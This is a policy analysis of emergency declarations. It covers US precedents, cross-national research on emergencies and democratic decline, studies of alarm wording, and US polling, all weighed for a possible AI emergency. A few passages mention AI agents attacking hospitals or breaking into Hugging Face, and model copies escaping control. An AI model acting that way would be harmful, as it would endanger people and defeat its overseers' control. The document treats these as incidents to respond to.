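Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border on 15 February 2019. According to the Cato Institute's *Emergency Powers* (2022), he had shut down part of the government because Congress would not give him $5.6 billion for a border wall. He accepted the $1.375 billion Congress offered instead, then declared the emergency to get more, telling reporters, "I didn't need to do this, but I'd rather do it much faster."

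Goitein describes this as a break with earlier restraint. Presidents had made only five declarations outside IEEPA since 1976, all after sudden events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina.

Trump's declaration activated a 1982 law that lets the Pentagon redirect military construction funds to projects that support troops in an emergency. Presidents had used it only twice before, for the Gulf War and after the 2001 attacks. The administration announced a plan to spend about $8 billion on the border wall, including the money from Congress, and $3.6 billion of that depended on the emergency. Most of the rest came from the Treasury and from a Pentagon programme against drug smuggling, both of which Trump could have used without declaring an emergency.

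The Pentagon found the $3.6 billion by postponing 127 construction projects at military bases, including a school in Kentucky for soldiers' children.

Both chambers voted to end the emergency in March 2019 and again in September, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House failed to override the first veto, by 248 votes to 181, and the Senate failed to override the second, by 53 to 36. (Cato treats the two override votes as parts of one attempt.) Twelve Republican senators had voted for the March resolution, but its support in the Senate still fell short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

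The lawsuits moved slowly. In December 2019 a judge in Texas blocked the use of the military construction money, but an appeals court let it resume a month later. In October 2020 a different appeals court, in California, ruled that the spending was unlawful because the wall was not military construction and the troops did not need it. The appeals court in the Texas case then ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, by which time construction had been under way for months.

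President Biden ended the emergency on 20 January 2021, five days after Trump had renewed it. By then, the government had used money from all these sources to build about 458 miles of barrier, most of which replaced older barriers. The Pentagon later returned more than $2 billion to the postponed projects, so the government spent less than half of the money the emergency made available.

Emergency powers let Trump start building the wall against the wishes of Congress, but he needed Congress to build on the scale he wanted. He reinstated the emergency on his first day back in office in 2025 and renewed it in January 2026. The largest sum for the wall came in July 2025, when a Congress controlled by his party approved about $46.5 billion, nearly 13 times what he had obtained with the 1982 law.

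### Iran, and the emergencies that never end

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later President Carter declared a national emergency, the first under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and froze the Iranian government's property under US jurisdiction. Banks held most of it, so the order worked almost immediately.

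The freeze gave the United States something to offer in return for the hostages. Under an agreement of 19 January 1981, Iran released them and the United States unblocked most of the assets, setting some aside to pay claims against Iran. The assets were central to the deal, but we can't attribute it to the freeze alone, because Iran was at war with Iraq and needed the money, and Ronald Reagan was about to take office.

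The hostages held in Iran came home in January 1981, but the national emergency with respect to Iran is still in force. In The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), Trump renewed it on 3 November because "our relations with Iran have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still carrying out the 1981 agreement. The quoted phrase is an understatement, since the United States had been at war with Iran earlier in the year. The wording has barely changed in decades, which suggests that the annual renewals receive little thought.

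President Bill Clinton declared a second Iran emergency in 1995, and it supports most of the later sanctions. The Brennan Center notes that it technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because officials had issued the previous renewal early and then missed the new anniversary. American sanctions on Iran continued as usual.

Forty-seven national emergencies were clearly in force on 24 June 2026, by a count from the Brennan Center's list. Another six may also have been in force, but the list shows no recent renewal for them. Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент* reports that Trump declared a new emergency on 27 August to keep dangerous foreign equipment out of the electricity grid. That brings the total to at least 48, unless some have ended since June. Trump had declared a very similar emergency in May 2020, which Biden suspended and nobody appears to have renewed.

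Most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or criminals, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. But senators were shocked to discover four national emergencies in force in 1973, and by 2022 there were 40, according to the Cato Institute. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to consider every six months whether each one should end, but Congress has almost never done so, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025).

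Presidents rarely have a reason to end a national emergency. In September, Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared three days after the 2001 attacks. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, who worked on the related financial sanctions as a Treasury official under Bush. She wrote that nobody had decided to make the system permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

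Trump also declares new emergencies much faster than his predecessors did. Presidents averaged about seven per four-year term between 1981 and the start of 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 in the first 17 months of Trump's second term. Using a broader measure, the Associated Press found in 2025 that 30 of his 150 executive orders by then, or one in five, had cited some kind of emergency power or authority. That count covers only part of the year, and he signed 225 orders in all of 2025.

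If Trump declared an emergency over AI, it would join about 50 others. Reporters would still cover it, but few officials would treat the declaration alone as a sign that something extraordinary had happened.

### Money, an agency and an end point

Declarations worked fastest when the money or property already existed and an agency was ready to act on it. Carter's Treasury could freeze Iranian deposits because American banks held them, and Trump's Pentagon could take money from a construction budget that Congress had already approved. In March 2020 Trump used the Stafford Act against COVID-19 and gained access to a disaster fund of more than $40 billion. The opioid emergency had capable agencies but almost no money and few relevant powers.

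The United States has no fund for AI emergencies. The closest is the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, for which Congress approved $100 million in 2021, a small sum for a large incident. The homeland security secretary can open the fund by declaring a "significant incident". The declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. An attack by AI agents on a group of hospitals would probably qualify. The money would help the hospitals repair their networks but would not pay for anyone to investigate or restrain the model behind the attack.

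Existing agencies have only some of the powers that an effective response to an AI emergency would need. Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but can't order a company to withdraw one. The American cybersecurity agency can help victims and share warnings, but it could order shutdowns only if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The European Commission can already restrict models on the EU market. A developer can suspend a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall weights that are already public.

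A clear end point seems to affect whether a declaration ends more than whether it works. Health authorities declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest time the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. Officials can therefore defend the figure even to people who want the emergency to continue. Kenya and Nigeria had both started that countdown by mid-November. The Iran emergency also had an obvious end point, when the hostages were freed, but the law did not require any president to end it then.

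Whether an AI emergency could have an end point like that would depend on the danger. After an incident involving AI agents, investigators could check that the agents had stopped running, no copies of the model had escaped and the company had fixed the fault. No comparable test exists for the danger of superintelligence. A developer could show that its current model is safe, but the next one might not be, and researchers do not agree on what evidence would show that the danger had passed.

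Legislators could use a list of tasks instead, as Arizona did. The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would likewise last until a new regulator was running and had set clear rules. Anyone could check whether that had happened. But the government could meet both conditions without making AI any safer, and a president who wanted the pause to continue could delay appointing the regulator.

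## What cross-country studies say about emergencies and democracy

A government that can prolong an emergency can also use the time to weaken its parliament, courts or press. Researchers comparing dozens of countries have found that democracies decline more often while an emergency is in force than at other times. It is much harder to show that the declaration causes the decline, because governments usually declare emergencies when something has already gone badly wrong.

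Researchers have many emergencies to study. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter in a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. At least 125 governments declared one over COVID-19.

### Does the emergency cause the decline?

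Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years. So the estimate depends a good deal on choices about data or method, and neither figure is precise.

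Both percentages are also relative. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

The two political scientists measured erosion using ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 3,000 country experts. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they report that the ratings show 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse 86 percent of the time. They give no matching figure for declines without an emergency, so we can't tell whether the emergencies made collapse more likely.

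Lührmann and Rooney controlled for other factors that affect democracies, such as economic development and inequality. This addresses the possibility that poorer countries both declare more emergencies and lose their democracies more often. It does not fully separate the effect of a declaration from the effect of the crisis behind it, since a coup attempt can both damage a democracy and prompt a declaration. It also can't rule out that a leader who already meant to weaken democracy declared the emergency as part of that plan.

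Turkey illustrates both problems. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdogan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people, fired more than 140,000 and shut down 1,500 civil groups. The decrees made this much easier, but Turkish democracy was already in decline before the coup attempt, and Erdogan would surely have cracked down on his opponents in some form after it. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse.

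*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, gives a further reason for caution. It describes three ways terrorism might harm a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist style of politics. The essay tentatively gives more weight to the last two, which can cause harm without a declaration of emergency.

The comparison could also understate the danger, because some governments get similar powers without declaring anything. The Israel Democracy Institute (2026) reports that India's government issued many presidential orders that amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree". A study that counts only national declarations would classify those years as normal. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *This Time is Different?* (2022) that many governments used decrees instead of declaring an emergency during the pandemic.

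In his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney used a stricter method called instrumental variables. It requires something that affects the strength of a country's emergency powers but has no other connection with the outcome. Rooney chose how specific a country's constitution is, and found that strong emergency powers gave democratic leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. The finding depends on constitutional specificity having no other link to conflict, which is hard to be sure of because countries with specific constitutions may differ from others in age and legal tradition. In one of the few results in this research that favour emergency powers, he also found that greater executive discretion helped states fight domestic terrorism, although it encouraged them to overreact.

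### What the wording of a constitution changes

Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions on six points. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency: who can declare it, who must approve it and what grounds are allowed. The other three measure the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, an earlier study by Bjørnskov and Voigt, found that easier rules for declaring an emergency lead governments to declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. A government facing riots may be determined enough to declare an emergency whatever the rules are. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022) found that governments in the Muslim world were more likely to use emergency provisions that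 were politically easy to invoke. They were also more likely to increase repression after terrorist events if the constitution gave them more discretion.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, examined how governments in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions responded to terrorist attacks, so every country compared had faced a broadly similar kind of crisis. Declaring an emergency was generally followed by substantially more repression, and countries already under an emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. But governments tend to declare emergencies after the worst attacks, when more violence and a harsher response are both likely anyway. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it.

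Eric Neumayer concluded in 2013 that democracies do not substantially increase human rights violations during emergencies, while autocracies do. This is compatible with the increase in repression in the 79 countries if that increase came largely from governments that were not very democratic, which is possible because a country can have a Western-style constitution and ignore it.

Natural disasters allow a fairer comparison than terrorism or riots because a government cannot cause an earthquake to justify using emergency powers. In data on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, disasters affecting the same number of people killed more of them in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater emergency powers. The power to suspend rights was most clearly linked to deaths. But the pattern was much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. That makes it less likely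 that misuse of the powers caused the extra deaths, and more likely that these countries have other problems, such as poor rescue services.

### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so researchers could compare how governments responded to the same disease rather than to different emergencies, such as a flood and a rebellion.

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) used V-Dem data on 144 countries from March to December 2020. It combined seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, based mainly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, into an index from 0 to 1. The index excludes postponed elections and counts a lockdown only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, so it measures abuse rather than how strict a government was.

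Only 14 countries had no violations. Ninety seriously restricted the media, 51 imposed emergency measures without a time limit, and in 29 the legislature largely lost its ability to hold the executive to account. More democratic countries generally had fewer violations (a moderate correlation of −0.55), but some democracies scored worse than some autocracies.

The same researchers tested whether the violations saved lives by comparing countries' reported COVID-19 deaths, adjusting for deaths in the previous quarter, health spending, the age of the population and other differences. They found no relationship between a country's overall violation score and its reported deaths. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths, but Edgell and colleagues suspect that those countries hid deaths. Nine months of data can't prove that the violations had no effect on deaths, but the results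 make it hard to argue that governments had to break democratic standards to protect people.

The violations also declined. A follow-up by Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), also titled *Pandemic Backsliding*, compared the second quarters of 2020 and 2021. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18, the number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. The researchers concluded that the worst fears for democracy had not come true, though many emergency measures still had no end date.

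Elections recovered too. Governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*. In the first eight months of 2020, no democracy postponed an election without setting a new date.

### Which safeguards helped

Safeguards on emergency powers are hard to evaluate. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13 percent, unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. But a declaration was also more likely to be unconstitutional if a second chamber of parliament had to approve it, even though that requirement is meant as a safeguard.

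One explanation is that every extra requirement is another rule that a government can break. A president who expects to lose a vote in the upper house may declare an emergency without one, which would be lawful if no approval were required. The finding is therefore weak evidence against legislative approval. More usefully, among 97 emergencies that followed domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful ones in countries whose constitutions allow emergencies for more reasons, and in countries in recession.

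The newest study, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026), partly reverses earlier findings. It reports that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. Permissive emergency provisions raised the risk, as in earlier studies, but so did a stronger rule of law. Perhaps democracies that rarely needed emergency powers had little practice in using them properly. Strong courts may also make violations easier to identify. Canada's 2022 emergency, for instance, looks worse than many others because judges were independent enough to rule against it.

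A strong rule of law still seems to protect democracy itself. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of pandemic research, cites a study by Lewkowicz and colleagues in which countries with a stronger rule of law and more democratic elections had a lower risk of backsliding. An unlawful order that a court cancels in a month probably does less harm than a lawful one that nobody can challenge.

Courts made a difference in several countries. Kolvani and colleagues describe how Lesotho's prime minister shut down parliament in March 2020 and the High Court ruled the next month that he had acted illegally. Parliament resumed, and the country's violation score fell from 0.4 to 0.1. Courts in El Salvador ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions, but he defied them and in May 2021 orchestrated a purge of the judges. Court review also has drawbacks. According to *COVID‐19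 and democratic resilience*, some courts forced governments to withdraw measures that were useful against the virus, including certain quarantine and testing rules.

The best recent example of a legislature ending an emergency comes from South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Within three hours, the 190 members who had reached the National Assembly voted unanimously to lift it. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. South Korea's constitution requires the president to obey such a majority vote, and the US Congress had an equivalent power until 1983.

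Time limits on emergency powers are popular, but the evidence on their effects is limited. The V-Dem researchers counted a missing time limit as a violation in itself, so their index can't show whether countries with time limits behaved better in other ways. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that the powers will end. France ended its two-year terrorism emergency in 2017 after putting versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

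There is no strong indication either way on whether constitutional safeguards limit abuse of emergency powers, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers. Mexico has declared a state of emergency only once under its 1917 constitution, in 1942, while other countries have been under almost permanent states of emergency despite having formal safeguards.

### How far the results apply to AI

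These studies cover wars, unrest, terrorism, disasters and disease, in which governments typically restrict millions of people through curfews, arrests or censorship. An AI declaration would first affect a few companies, and officials could halt a training run without jailing journalists or closing parliament. The 75 percent figure therefore probably overstates the danger of a narrow order about computing power. It is more relevant to a broad declaration that also lets officials control AI models' answers to the public, since media restrictions were the most common abuse during the pandemic.

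The trigger matters too, since Bjørnskov and colleagues found political turmoil more likely than natural disasters to lead to an unlawful emergency. If AI agents disabled a country's hospitals, the emergency would resemble a natural disaster in that the government's opponents could see for themselves that it had happened. A declaration based on a forecast about superintelligence would be closer to political turmoil, because it would depend on the government's own judgement of a disputed threat.

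Most of the fall in pandemic violations came during 2020, before vaccines were widely available. By the last quarter of that year, the number of countries with major violations had dropped to 20. Governments can therefore reduce violations while a danger continues, which is mildly encouraging for AI. But they could track the pandemic by counting cases and deaths. The danger from superintelligence has no such agreed measure, so a government could more easily claim that harsh measures were still necessary.

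This research is also hard to apply to the countries where campaigners are asking for action on AI. The United States, Britain and Canada get their emergency powers mainly from ordinary statutes, so scores based on constitutional texts capture little of those powers. The United States has also had at least one national emergency in force every day since November 1979, so researchers have no recent American years without one for comparison.

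None of the studies tests a symbolic declaration, a threat recognition or an incident power. Incident powers still deserve some of the same caution, because the use of decrees in India and elsewhere shows that a government can gather power without declaring an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow open-ended shutdown orders, with the courts as the main outside check. The courts would protect a company only if the government obeyed their rulings. Lesotho's government obeyed its courts, but El Salvador's did not.

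## How people respond to the words emergency, crisis and extinction

A symbolic declaration gives nobody new powers, so it can only work by changing what people think or do. Research on climate change has found that the word "emergency" makes almost no difference, although campaigners usually hope it will help. The best experiments on AI are about extinction rather than emergency. Opinion polls show strong support for regulating AI, but not whether alarming language produced that support.

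### "Climate emergency" against "climate change"

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested the terms on social media, where many people encounter them. According to Grist, an environmental magazine, they showed more than 2,300 people invented news tweets that mentioned a "climate emergency", a "climate crisis" or "climate change". Some tweets were about threats such as wildfires, some about responses such as youth protests or new state climate plans, and some about both.

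The choice of term had no effect on people's fear or hope, their belief that people could solve the problem together, their support for climate policies or their plans to take political action. The only difference was that "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy, as Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports.

The subject of the tweets mattered more than the wording. News of damage made people more afraid and less confident that action would help, while news of action tended to make them hopeful. If the same is true of AI, a politician who calls it an emergency and then lists possible disasters may weaken their case more with the list than with the word "emergency".

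Feldman told Grist that people may have stopped noticing the stronger terms. One report found that "climate emergency" had become 76 times more common in three years. The phrase "AI emergency" is still new, so it might have a larger effect than "climate emergency" did.

Calling AI an emergency might raise less concern than a more familiar term would, because people seem to respond less to terms they don't know. *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra, 2024) randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms and asked how concerned they were and how urgent the matter seemed. "Climate change" and "global warming" caused the most concern and "climate justice" the least, with "crisis" and "emergency" in between. The study found no evidence that "crisis" or "emergency" made the problem seem more urgent. People who didn't know a term were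 generally less likely to express concern about it or to support climate policies.

Support for climate policy was about the same whichever term people saw, according to *Just say “climate change”*, the USC Price School's own publicity for the study. The article still calls the gentler wording "more effective", which overstates the result. The paper itself describes the differences in willingness to act as "small at best", in a passage quoted by the British Psychological Society. Party mattered far more than wording, with 91 percent of Democrats expressing concern about "climate change", compared with 37 percent of Republicans.

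The widest test also found that no term changed how willing people were to act. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu, 2024) compared ten terms, including "global boiling", among 6,132 people. The study recruited in 63 countries and then repeated the experiment in the United States. Its statistical method can measure evidence that a term has no effect, rather than only failing to find one, and that evidence was strong. In the first experiment, 74 percent of people were already willing to act, so a stronger word had limited room to raise the figure. But the terms also made no difference in the American experiment, where 57 percent were willing.

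Some critics fear that strong language does harm. One, quoted in New Statesman (2021), thought crisis messaging fuels "a state of panic and powerlessness". *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling on reactions* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) found little sign of this. In a telephone survey of 1,892 people in Taiwan, half answered 13 questions about "climate change" and half answered the same questions about the "climate crisis". In the full sample, the two groups gave very similar answers to every question, including the one about whether people could tackle the problem together.

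Hung and Bayrak did report a backlash in some groups. Among people who heard "crisis", men said they discussed the subject less often with family and friends, and those with a hierarchical view of society had less faith in collective action. But the researchers made 130 comparisons, covering ten groups and 13 questions, and found eight significant differences. Chance alone would produce six or seven at the usual threshold. The largest differences came from a group of fewer than 60 people. A man might also truthfully say that he talks less about "the climate crisis" than about "climate change" because he doesn't use the first phrase.

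All these experiments exposed people to a term briefly and then recorded what they said, so they can't show what years of hearing it would do. They also changed only a word in a text, while a government's declaration involves a signing, days of news coverage and perhaps new spending. People may reasonably conclude that the government knows something they don't. The German study of electric car registrations comes closer to testing this because it followed real declarations, and it also found no effect. Nobody has yet been able to measure how the public would respond to a formal declaration about AI.

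### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Many critics of the AI extinction debate argue that it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornographic images of real people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

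The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

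Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. (Only the third experiment asked for all three ratings.)

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is a modest but consistent change, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The evidence was weaker when the question used a 10-point scale.

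Reading about extinction had inconsistent effects on concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of the distraction critics would predict. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the many predictions they were testing. The third and largest experiment didn't reproduce the drop, and its estimate was slightly positive.

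The critics' claim about the public therefore looks wrong, or at least the effect is too small and unstable to worry about. Their claim about politics is harder to test with surveys. A respondent can be very worried about both extinction and bias, but a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. A committee that spends the spring on a superintelligence ban may not get round to automated hiring.

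People in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and more capable of causing them, whatever they had read. A politician who wants to reach voters already worried about AI might do better to start with hacking or, as Sanders did, with jobs, although the experiments measured concern rather than votes.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test two other messages that politicians often use: that AI threatens national security, and that the United States must beat China. Their findings therefore don't show whether ControlAI was wise to build its British campaign around national security. Polls give only a hint of how people respond to such messages. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important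 to stay ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the survey asked people to choose between the two goals, and a speech that makes only the case for the race might still change some minds.

### What Americans want done about AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters have found similar results. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

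Republican politicians who oppose regulation disagree with many of their own voters. Navigator found that 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. A Reuters/Ipsos survey of voters that ended on 5 October found that the same share supported stricter government regulation, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

Fewer people support a pause. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the September Reuters/Ipsos survey, 55 percent called slowing AI down a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. In a Politico poll the same month, 48 percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31 percent favoured continuing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of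 Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). These were separate polls with different questions, but support seems to fall as the proposal becomes more concrete.

The figure was higher in a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In that poll, 72 percent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 percent preferred to speed it up (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). The difference doesn't show that support has fallen since, because the 2023 question offered a choice between slower and faster, and many people who aren't sure that a slowdown is good would still choose it over acceleration.

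A ban on superintelligence is also popular, at least in polls for organisations that want one. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Some of them would therefore accept superintelligence once it was safe, so the figure overstates support for the Sanders and Casar bill, which contains no such exception. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025 found 60 percent in favour of outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

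Answers on extinction depend heavily on the wording of the question. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that found a much lower figure than the rest.

| Poll | What people agreed with | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023, voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% in each main party | Axios |
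| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, registered voters | AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | 62% | CNA |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |

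Almost anyone who thinks disaster is possible can agree that AI "could" destroy humanity. The ABC question measures something closer to an expectation. Campaigners can fairly quote any of these figures, but "a third of Americans see a high risk" is more informative and still alarming.

The ABC poll also suggests that people worry more about AI hacking secure computer systems, which 73 percent saw as a high risk, and eliminating many jobs, which 65 percent saw as one. Concerns followed the same order in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments two years earlier.

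In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, quoted word for word, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 percent agreed, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The difference is a reason not to generalise from one group to another.

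The year's incidents seem to have changed opinion less than might be expected. The 62 percent in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll was about the same as in August 2025, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. Most people who believe that AI might escape control apparently believed it already. Support for regulation rose six points over roughly the same period, so the incidents may have affected what people want done more than how dangerous they think AI is. But the two trends come from different pollsters, and the rise could have other causes, such as growing concern about jobs or data centres.

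Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Poll respondents don't have to live with the results of their answers, so someone who supports a pause in a survey might oppose it if it closed a local employer or raised the price of a service she used. The November votes on local data centres are better evidence, because those voters were making actual decisions.

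### The two figures in Sanders's speech

Sanders said in his speech that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that 81 percent believe Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. He gives no source for either number in the remarks quoted by The New Republic.

The first figure is credible. Giella attributes it to Gallup, and the ABC poll found something similar. About two-thirds of Americans in that poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own communities.

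The second figure, 81 percent, has no clear source and is much higher than the result of a similar question in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 54 percent of registered voters said that Congress was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all. The wording could explain part of the gap, because a voter may think Congress takes AI seriously but has done too little. The answer options could explain more. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI would be good or bad, almost a third of people were unsure or gave no answer. A poll that offers only "enough" and "not enough" would push most of them to pick one. The 81 percent figure is best left out of the argument until someone identifies the poll behind it, though 54 percent is still a majority.

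Neither of Sanders's figures tells us how many people want the government to declare an emergency.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The Cato Institute has objected that if a government declared an AI emergency and no disaster followed, people might take the next warning less seriously. Weather warnings provide the best evidence on this, because forecasters issue them often and people soon learn whether the storm came.

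The most worrying result is that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) reported this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, when about three in four warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with notably more of them, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences, but areas with many false alarms may still differ in ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

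Studies disagree on whether people consciously learn to ignore warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false had little to do with the true rate and did not predict their behaviour. In a survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), people who thought false alarms were common trusted the weather service less, and that lower trust made them less likely to say they would respond to a warning. The results may differ because the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour.

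A single false alarm seems to have little effect on how people respond to the next warning. In 1996 two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened South Carolina within about two months, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned South Carolina residents and found little sign that the false alarm over Bertha had affected what they did about Fran. Residents considered the storm and their own situation as well as what officials said.

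Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment on how repeated false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. They made worse decisions when the advice produced a very high rate of false alarms, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

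That last finding is useful for AI because most of the well-known warnings are already stated as probabilities. If people survive the next few decades, that won't prove Hinton's estimate wrong. An emergency declaration lacks this advantage because a government either declares one or doesn't. Officials could partly make up for this by publishing their estimate of the risk with the declaration.

Tornado research can't settle the question for AI, because a tornado warning proves true or false within an hour or so, while a forecast about superintelligence may take decades. The public may decide the warning was wrong before then. Someone who heard in 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may already feel misled by 2029, a year before the forecast's deadline.

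False alarms can also make officials more cautious. Some observers think that criticism of WHO over influenza in 2009 contributed to its delay in declaring an emergency over Ebola in 2014, although the reasons given in the leaked emails were different. A minister who declared an AI emergency and saw nothing happen for six months would probably want stronger evidence before declaring another.

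## The arguments for and against a declaration

Legislators, judges and civil servants have to accept a declaration, as well as voters. Political scientists use the term "securitization" for the process in which a political actor presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*.

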